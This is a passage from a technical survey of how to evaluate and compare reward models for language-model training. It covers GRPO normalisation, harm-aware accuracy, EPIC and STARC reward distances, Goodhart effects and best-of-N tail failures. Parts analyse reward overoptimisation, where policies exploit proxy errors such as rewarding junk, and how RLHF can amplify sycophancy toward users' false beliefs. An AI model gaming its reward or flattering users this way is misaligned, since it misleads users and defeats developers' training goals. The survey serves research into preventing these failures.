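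When training had covered half of the prompts, the gain in reference reward across the six models had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. This contrast depends heavily on the shrunken sixth model, which is artificial. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so those five can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

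Four further set-ups used a smaller policy and varied the fine-tuning data, the reference model or the scaling method. The correlation between variance and the gain in reference reward was only 0.26 to 0.41 in these set-ups. Variance better predicted how fast the reward model's own score rose, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.94. This makes sense, because a reward model with large gaps between its scores changes the policy quickly whether or not the responses get better. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the reference gain better than variance alone in every set-up, though in one the correlation was still only 0.29.

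Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter RM-Tulu-V2 gave the largest reference gain for one version of Llama-3.2-1B (0.320, versus 0.280 for the runner-up) but the smallest for the instruction-tuned version (0.097, versus 0.124 for the best). RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its scores rose the most during training, but it was the least accurate on-policy and never gave the largest reference gain.

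### How much does GRPO's normalisation remove?

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales the scores before using them. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score r with

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO subtracts the mean of a prompt's scores and divides by their standard deviation, so adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect. ArmoRM with its scores scaled down would therefore give the same updates as the original, apart from rounding. Low variance slows GRPO much less when it comes from uniformly small gaps between scores, because the division enlarges them.

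Whether the relative sizes of the gaps between scores affect training depends on the size of the group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other −1, so two reward models that rank every response alike, without ties, give the same training signal. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps still matter. If a group contains one copy of each response from the example above, Model 1's scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while Model 2's become −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76. The middle response gets no push under Model 1, but under Model 2 it is pushed up almost as strongly as the best response.

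Vojnovic and Yun find that as the group grows, the normalised reward approaches the ordinary average reward divided by its standard deviation for that prompt. This is like giving each prompt its own β. But the exponential formula doesn't describe GRPO's end point exactly, because GRPO also uses a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The formula applies again without the division and with the usual KL penalty.

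Some versions of GRPO omit the division by the group's standard deviation. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), for example, leave it out of their main experiments in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean only rescales RLOO, while dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. A developer comparing two reward models therefore needs to know whether the training code divides by the standard deviation and how large its groups are.

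A drawback of normalisation is that it removes the size of the score gap in a group of two, as DPO labels do, so an arbitrary preference between equally good answers affects the policy as strongly as a clear one. The evidence that normalisation helps is mixed. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026), normalising each prompt separately beat both no normalisation and a single scale for all prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the three were statistically indistinguishable with a 7-billion-parameter model.

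Razin and colleagues repeated part of their public-model experiment with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, two of the reward models were each 70.0% accurate on the policy's own responses, but training with one raised the reference reward by 0.131 and training with the other raised it by 0.067. The model that produced the smaller increase had higher variance and higher off-policy accuracy, so none of these measures explains the difference. Two equally accurate models can misrank different pairs, and some errors may harm training more than others.

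### Which mistakes matter

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify a reward model's errors by their effect on training. The analysis covers a single prompt and a simplified policy with exact gradients. It starts from the same expression for how fast a response's logit changes, which is the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

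An error is usually *benign* if the wrongly scored response stays below the policy's average score, because training makes that response less likely anyway. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. Errors about very rare responses are also benign, but the theorem requires those responses to be rarer the longer training runs.

*Harmful* errors include giving a bad response the top score, so that the policy learns to produce it. A bad response with a middling score can also do harm. If the policy writes it more often than the best response, training may first raise the bad response's probability and then stall.

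The same stalling makes some errors beneficial. In one of the researchers' simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses with a reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward starts at 0, so the mediocre response's logit initially rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast as the best response's 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

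Lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 made the policy move straight to the best response. A score of −0.99 would have almost the same effect without changing the ranking. Without a KL penalty, the original and −0.99 versions of the reward have the same optimum, with all the probability on the best response, but the policy reaches it far sooner with the lower score.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained it with GRPO on 96 responses per prompt. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise. These rewards never rank two responses in opposite orders, though the all-or-nothing reward ties some pairs that partial credit separates. When one instruction was much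 easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit. In the same setting, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as correct if the chosen response outscores every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy, which Shang and colleagues derive from their analysis, is more lenient. It counts the item as correct if

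highest score of a rejected response < max(score of the chosen response, policy's average score on the prompt).

Suppose a reward model gives a policy's responses to a prompt an average score of 2. If it gives the chosen response 0.5 and the rejected one 1, it has the order wrong, but training would push both down, so harm-aware accuracy does not count the mistake. It would count the mistake if the rejected response scored 3. The measure is specific to a policy because it depends on this average, which has to be estimated from samples (ten per prompt in the paper's experiments). Stretching the scores without changing their order can also change the result, because it moves the average.

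Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four language models with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the reference. The table gives Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in reference reward, calculated from their published results. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

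| Starting policy | Correlation: ordinary | Correlation: harm-aware | Gain lost: ordinary | Gain lost: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helps with the two Llama models and does little for the others. Even its best correlation is weak. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. A variant that gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write was not consistently better. All versions did much worse when measured on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts.

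Ordinary and harm-aware accuracy can both fail to identify a reward model that makes a policy worse, as internlm2-1.8b shows. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, sixth of the 13 reward models. Training with it raised OLMo's reference reward by 0.281, the largest gain from any of the 13, but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's by 1.945. A GPT judge preferred that Llama policy's responses to the untrained model's on only 0.9% of prompts. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for the same policy was an unremarkable 85.0%.

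### When win rates and average scores point opposite ways

Differences in score gaps can also change which behaviour training encourages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user states a false belief, comparing responses that agree with the user to responses that correct the mistake. They prove that raters can prefer the agreeing response in nearly every such pair while a reward model that fits the raters' preferences perfectly gives agreeing responses a lower average score.

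The construction needs only a few very low scores. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score 3 and the other 10% score −30. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that leads by 3 wins 95% of the time, so agreeing responses win about 0.9 × 95% = 86% of comparisons. Their average score is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3. Raising the low score from −30 to −20 would change the average to +0.7 and leave the ranking unchanged.

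The strength of optimisation determines which of the two figures predicts the trained policy. Shapira and colleagues show that average scores determine the direction of change when optimisation is weak (large β). Otherwise, the direction depends on the averages of exp(score/β), which give extra weight to high scores. In the example with −30, suppose half of the starting policy's responses agree with the user. Training with β = 1 raises that share to 95%, because the exponential of −30 is practically zero and the scores of 3 dominate the average. Agreement falls only if β is above about 150, and then by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so the win rate is the better guide in this example.

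Rare high scores can mislead in the other direction, even when they aren't extreme. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of correcting responses score 0 and 10% score 5. Agreeing responses average 1, compared with 0.5 for correcting responses, and outscore them in 90% of pairs. Training with β = 10 raises agreement from 50% to 51%, but training with β = 1 cuts it to 15%, because the policy shifts heavily toward the few correcting responses that score 5.

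Shapira and colleagues found that average reward scores predicted whether best-of-N would make a policy agree with a false belief more or less often. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N made another policy agree with the false belief more often as N grew, and on the rest it made the policy agree less often. The two kinds of response came from different system instructions, so part of the gap in scores may reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive style.

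## Is there a distance between reward functions that limits how far behaviour can differ?

A distance between two reward models would be enough to compare them if a small distance guaranteed that a policy trained on one could never do much worse by the other's standard. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the usual alternative the rollout method, which means training a policy on the reward and looking at what it does. This requires a training run for each reward, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result covers only the situation tested. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly chooses A when it is available, but otherwise chooses C, the worst option.

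### Why subtracting the scores fails

The most obvious distance between two reward models can be large when they agree on which response is better and small when they disagree, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the models' scores. If one model scores two responses 0 and 1 and another scores them 0 and 100, the distance is 99, although both always prefer the second response. If one model scores them 0 and 0.01 and the other 0 and −0.01, the distance is only 0.02, although the models always disagree.

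A useful distance therefore has to ignore scale and anything else that can't affect behaviour. Ignoring scale suits a developer who retunes β for each reward model, but not one who keeps β fixed.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), for tasks such as mazes and robot control. In these tasks, an agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) each time it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′.

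EPIC begins by removing "potential shaping", a change to the reward that never alters which policy is best. Shaping gives every state a height Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the discount factor γ sets how much less later rewards count. The agent earns a bonus for climbing and pays it back on the way down, so in the long run the total depends only on where it started. EPIC cancels these terms by replacing R with a canonicalised reward:

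C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. The next step is to sample many transitions from a "coverage distribution" and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

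Let π_A and π_B be the best policies for rewards A and B. Gleave and colleagues prove that

reward A lost by using π_B instead of π_A ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of A's rewards. K has to be large enough that neither policy ever makes a transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that π_B makes, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

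### The same calculation for single responses

A chatbot's reply to one prompt is a task with a single step: the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing follows. Setting γ to 0 reduces the canonicalised reward to

r(x, y) − average of r(x, Y),

the response's score minus the mean score for its prompt. This removes the constant C(x). One adjustment is necessary. EPIC draws the random action from the same distribution in every state, which here would mean scoring a recipe as an answer to a maths question. It makes more sense to draw Y from responses to the prompt x.

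In the example below, the two models rank the responses to each prompt in the same order.

| Prompt | Model 1: scores | Minus mean | Model 2: scores | Minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1.9, 2 | −1.3, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Second | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 | −4, −3, −2 | −1, 0, 1 |

The raw scores have a correlation of −0.77 and a distance of 0.94, which would make the models near-opposites. After subtracting the means, the correlation is 4/√(4 × 4.54) = 0.94 and the distance is 0.18. The remaining distance comes from the first prompt, which reuses the scores that led to different policies in the earlier example.

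The distance also distinguishes ArmoRM from the copy that Razin and colleagues made by shrinking its scores on half of the prompts. If the original scores are equally spread out on the two halves, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38, even though the copy is 100% accurate. Landesberg's correlation of 0.27 between GPT-5's grades and the reference, after removing prompt means, converts to a distance of 0.60, not far below the 0.71 for unrelated scores.

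### The choice of data decides the answer

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

| Reward | Distance: random policy | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | True reward earned after training |
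|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good policy, whichever data the researchers used. They then designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts never need to, so on data from either, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. Yet training on it produced one of the worst policies. Only data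 that mixed expert and random moves revealed the problem, because the expert moves take the agent round the wall and the random moves can then take it near that spot.

Very broad data cause a different problem. EPIC samples states at random, so its data include impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward's values for those are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment. In a task with bouncing balls, EPIC put a well-fitted reward 0.69 from the true one, about as far as an unrelated reward, although a policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the true reward. DARD put it at 0.03. In a robot-arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward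 than one learned from labels, but the policy trained on the first earned 33 and the policy trained on the second earned 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but by a small margin (0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels).

A single response has no next state, so DARD's correction does not apply to it. The reasoning behind the correction is still relevant, because reward models have learned from plausible responses to each prompt, and their scores for other responses mean little.

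### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues asked what a distance between reward functions must guarantee. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under reward R₁, and let range₁ be the gap in J₁ between the best and worst policies. Suppose a developer replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ earns at least as much as π₁ on average under another reward, R₂. The loss under R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂).

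- A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that every such replacement loses at most U · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂).
- It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such replacement loses at least L · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂).

A distance measure is sound if a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and complete if a large distance always means that loss is possible.

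Skalse and colleagues define their own distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance first removes shaping and any differences that average out over the environment's random next states, then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

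They also prove that EPIC is not sound. Its bound multiplies the distance by the size of R_A, which can be huge even when every policy earns nearly the same return. For example, two rewards may share enormous values on moves the environment never allows and disagree about every move it does allow. The shared values push the correlation towards 1, so the EPIC distance is small, but a policy trained on one reward may earn the lowest possible return under the other.

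EPIC's weaker guarantee is still useful because the loss, measured in A's own units, shrinks to zero as the distance does, and the bound holds for any environment with the same states and actions. Skalse and colleagues extended the bound from the two best policies to any pair of policies. When a developer compares several candidates with one fixed reference, the size of R_A is the same for all the candidates, so it can't distort the comparison.

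For single responses, the flaw largely disappears. The policy can give any response, and the standard deviation of a prompt's scores is never more than half their range. With scores centred on the prompt's mean, a few lines of algebra then give, for one prompt,

loss ≤ √(2/p) · range · D,

where p is the probability of the rarest response under the coverage distribution. The distance is sound, but the constant is enormous when some responses are very rare. If p is one in a million, D must be below 0.0007 before the bound rules out losing the whole range.

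In practice, STARC's advantage over EPIC was moderate. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating the distance by sampling is harder. In a robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, had an estimated distance of 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true one. The estimates were in the right order, but a developer couldn't have applied a fixed cut-off to them.

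### Low average error can hide a large loss

Rare responses matter because training against a reward favours high-scoring responses, even if they are rare in the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the data cover every possible action, a sufficiently small average error on the data guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error ε, some data distributions allow training to produce a bad policy. This is possible whenever the states and actions of some bad policy together make up less than a share ε of the data, because a learned reward can then be exact everywhere else and give top scores to whatever that policy does.

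A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, as Fluri and colleagues also show. Suppose half of a starting policy's responses are good, with a reference reward of 1, and nearly all the others are poor, with a reward of 0. One response in a million is junk, also with a reward of 0. The proxy matches the reference except that it gives junk a reward of 2.6. Its average error is 0.0000026 and its EPIC distance from the reference is 0.0026. Best-of-16 would choose junk on about one prompt in 60,000. But the optimal policy under KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 produces junk 95% of the time, and the average reference reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

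Capping the proxy's scores at 1 would prevent this, leaving the junk at about two in a million. Real training might also never sample the junk, but that is less likely if more common responses of the same kind also score well, because the policy can then move toward the junk gradually.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without bound. They think real reward models violate the independence assumption.

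Their measurements were fairly reassuring, though they covered only one reward model and one search method. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts by Llama-2-7B-chat looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences that the reward model overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score with a KL divergence of 13.35, far less than it could gain by choosing its ordinary responses more carefully.

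### A bound that uses correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee that suits language models better, because it covers any policy and takes the starting policy as the coverage distribution. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and reference on the starting policy's responses, and measure gains in standard deviations of each score. Then

reference gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

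The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. It penalises a move towards rare responses much more heavily than KL does. In the junk example, the KL divergence is only 13 but χ² is about 900,000. Under the bound, the reference reward can fall by at most 0.89 standard deviations, and it falls by that amount.

The bound can be applied to best-of-N one prompt at a time, using χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). If the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the lower bound becomes positive at the following correlations.

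| N | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.93 |

These thresholds are conservative. If the proxy and reference followed a joint normal distribution, any positive correlation would bring some gain. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27, below the 0.42 threshold, but using it to choose among four responses still brought 21% of the possible improvement.

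Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the reference. The starting policy averaged 16.37 on the reference. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, even though the two reward models' scores were correlated on the starting policy's responses. At its best setting, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty gave 16.94. Each was run five times, and the standard deviation for KL was 0.27, so χ² was not clearly better.

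### Can developers use these distances for language models?

The original guarantees are too loose to use directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so uniform coverage would make K in EPIC's bound enormous. Even with K = 1, a distance of 0.1, which requires a correlation of 0.98, would limit the loss only to 1.6 times the overall size of the scores. Drawing responses from the starting policy makes the distance easy to estimate, but that distance barely reflects agreement on responses that only appear later in training. Adding responses from policies already trained on each reward model would extend the coverage, as the mixture did for Mirage.

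Surveys still recommend these distances. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward models for language models. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider such distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have computed any of the three between language reward models and checked the result against trained policies.

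The closest recent test is a robotics paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which measured EPIC distances between hand-written reference rewards and reward code written by language models. On one set of robot-arm tasks, the code from most methods was about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within tasks, distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed, with rank correlations of −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a second set. The researchers had sampled transitions only from competent policies, the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage's flaw. EPIC also does not measure how quickly a policy can learn from a reward, which matters when every policy gets the same limited training.

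## Do two reward models agree on the best responses?

Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring response, so a measure that averages over all responses can miss the disagreements that affect it. Suppose model A ranks eight responses from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). Model B moves A's first choice to fifth place, and model C moves A's last choice to fourth place, with the other responses kept in order. B and C each disagree with A on four of the 28 pairs, but only B changes which response best-of-N returns.

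| Model | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

B and C each reverse four of A's 28 pairs, so both have a pairwise agreement of 85.7% with A, a tau of 0.71 and a rho of 0.76. But B and C give very different results when a developer draws some of the eight responses at random and keeps the best.

| Responses drawn | B's choice differs from A's | C's choice differs from A's |
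|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 49% | 6% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

With two responses, choosing the best is the same as comparing a pair. A larger sample is more likely to include the response A scores highest, which B underrates. It is also more likely to include a response that beats the one C overrates.

The rate of pairwise disagreement limits how often two reward models can give their top scores to different responses. When their top-scored responses differ, the models must disagree about which of those two responses is better. A draw of N responses contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that the top-scored responses differ is at most N(N − 1)/2 times the rate of pairwise disagreement. If two models disagree on 1% of pairs, their top-scored responses differ in at most 6% of draws of four. For draws of 15, which contain 105 pairs, the limit is 105% and therefore has no effect.

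*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) recommends measuring a reward model's error by pairwise disagreement rather than by the squared difference between scores. A tie in only one of the two models counts as half an error. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this measure, and it suits models that learn from pairs. But when N, the number of sampled responses, is large, the disagreement must be tiny to ensure that both models give the same response the top score.

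### Which part of the ranking best-of-N uses

*Whether or Where?* expresses the value of best-of-N as a weighted average over the whole ranking. Let u be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that a given response outscores, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that point. Then

average quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

A response at quantile u beats the other N − 1 responses with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1). This density is flat for N = 1 and shifts towards the top as N grows. At N = 64, about 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores.

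The formula also works when the true quality is unknown. If Q(u) is the average position in A's ranking of the responses that B places at quantile u, the integral gives the average position in A's ranking of the responses that B scores highest.

A fault only in the top 1% of scores can change the average quality of the winner by at most 1 − 0.99^N of the full quality range. This limit is 4% at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 100, so a reward model can work well at a small N and fail at a large one. *Whether or Where?* also proves that raising N can reduce quality only if Q(u) falls somewhere, and that good results up to one value of N never rule out a decline at a larger value.

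### Why a very high score can be a bad sign

The paper first considers scores equal to true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit but the error doesn't. The outcome then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the responses are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. A response that scores 5 is either correct with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. The chance that it is correct depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table gives this chance for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

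| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is 90 times as rare as an error of 4, and this ratio grows for larger errors. A higher score is therefore always better evidence of quality, and a larger N always helps. With Laplace errors, the ratio stays at 2.7, so the benefit of a larger N levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio falls towards 1, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As N grows, the quality of the top-scored response eventually falls back to that of a random response. In this example, quality in the heavy-tailed case peaks at N = 11.

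A higher correlation between score and quality delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with slightly heavier tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32. At N = 512, quality was 0.50 standard deviations below its peak with the lower correlation and 0.30 below with the higher one.

Even Gaussian errors can cause a failure if they are larger for bad responses. Suppose correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A correct response then outscores a wrong one 67% of the time, but if half of all responses are correct, more than 98% of those scoring 5 are wrong. In one such simulation in the paper, the reward model's rank accuracy (a form of pairwise accuracy) was 82.8%, but quality still declined after N = 32.

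Some evidence of this pattern comes from real reward models. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell at larger N. The variance alone doesn't show how often a wrong response got the highest score.

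### Failures in real pools of responses

To find such failures, *Whether or Where?* proposes a statistic called tail excess:

tail excess = average quality of the top-scoring responses − average quality of all responses.

If 60% of all responses are correct but only 50% of the top-scoring eighth are, the tail excess is −10 percentage points. A response chosen from that top eighth is then less likely to be correct than one chosen at random from all responses. Tail excess, like best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores.

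The researchers calculated the tail excess for 13 reward models on public data from Frick and colleagues, which contain 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models on five benchmarks. Only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark had a negative tail excess, all of them on MBPP+, a test of Python programming.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 (points) |
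|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The best N was 1 for four of these six models, so a developer would have done better without them. But none of the six had a rank accuracy much above the 50% expected by chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have shown that they were poor.

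The researchers confirmed this by using half of the prompts to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit on N, then checking whether the limit helped on the other half. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. Given one test where the limit helped and one where it didn't, tail excess distinguished them correctly 98.3% of the time and rank accuracy 97.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Limiting N raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average for the six failing combinations, but by only 0.9 points across all 65.

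These pools therefore contain no clear case of a reward model that ranks responses well overall but fails at the top. They have only 32 responses per prompt, so failures could still occur at much larger N. Averages can also hide opposite results for different policies. For example, Eurus-7B's tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

A separate experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school maths problems. When the four reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy up to N = 256. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to the competition problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, then dropped 6.0 points by N = 256. Its rank accuracy fell from 74.1% to 58.1%.

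Missing information about the question can't fully explain the failure. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format brought rank accuracy back to 69.8%, with no clear decline. Two copies of the same reward model could therefore prefer different top responses if their developers format the input differently.

### Errors among the best responses during training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the responses that deserve the highest scores. In their model, the reference rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is a function f of the reference reward that rearranges the scores but keeps them evenly spread. After KL-penalised training,

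average reference reward = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here f⁻¹(u) is the reference reward of a response with a proxy score of u. The weight e^(u/β) rises steeply with the score. When β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of proxy scores. The KL divergence depends only on β, so we can compare proxies at the same distance from the starting policy.

Their "top c% wrong" proxy matches the reference except that it reverses the order of the best c% of responses. If c is 10%, a response with a reference reward of 1 gets a proxy score of 0.9, and vice versa. Another proxy reverses the worst c% instead. Each proxy gets c² of all pairs wrong, which is 1% of pairs when c is 10%. The table shows the results of their formula for several such proxies. The average reference reward before training is 0.5.

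| Proxy | Pairwise agreement with the reference | Average reference reward, β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 99% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% reversed | 99% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Worst half reversed | 75% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 19% | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The last proxy gets 81% of pairs wrong, but at a low β, a policy trained on it is almost as good as one trained on the reference. Training on the proxy with its top half reversed causes overoptimisation. As β falls, the reference reward rises to about 0.63 and then drops back towards 0.5.

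Reversing the top 10% does much less harm. The responses this proxy scores highest are still in the reference's top tenth, so the loss never exceeds 0.1. Best-of-64 with this proxy would select a different response from the reference on about 99% of draws, but its selections would be better than 92% of responses on average, compared with 98% for the reference. The loss depends on how bad the proxy's top-scored responses are, as well as on whether they differ from the reference's.

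The theory also assumes that a response's proxy score depends only on its true quality, so it doesn't cover arbitrary preferences between equally good responses.

### What the rubric experiments show

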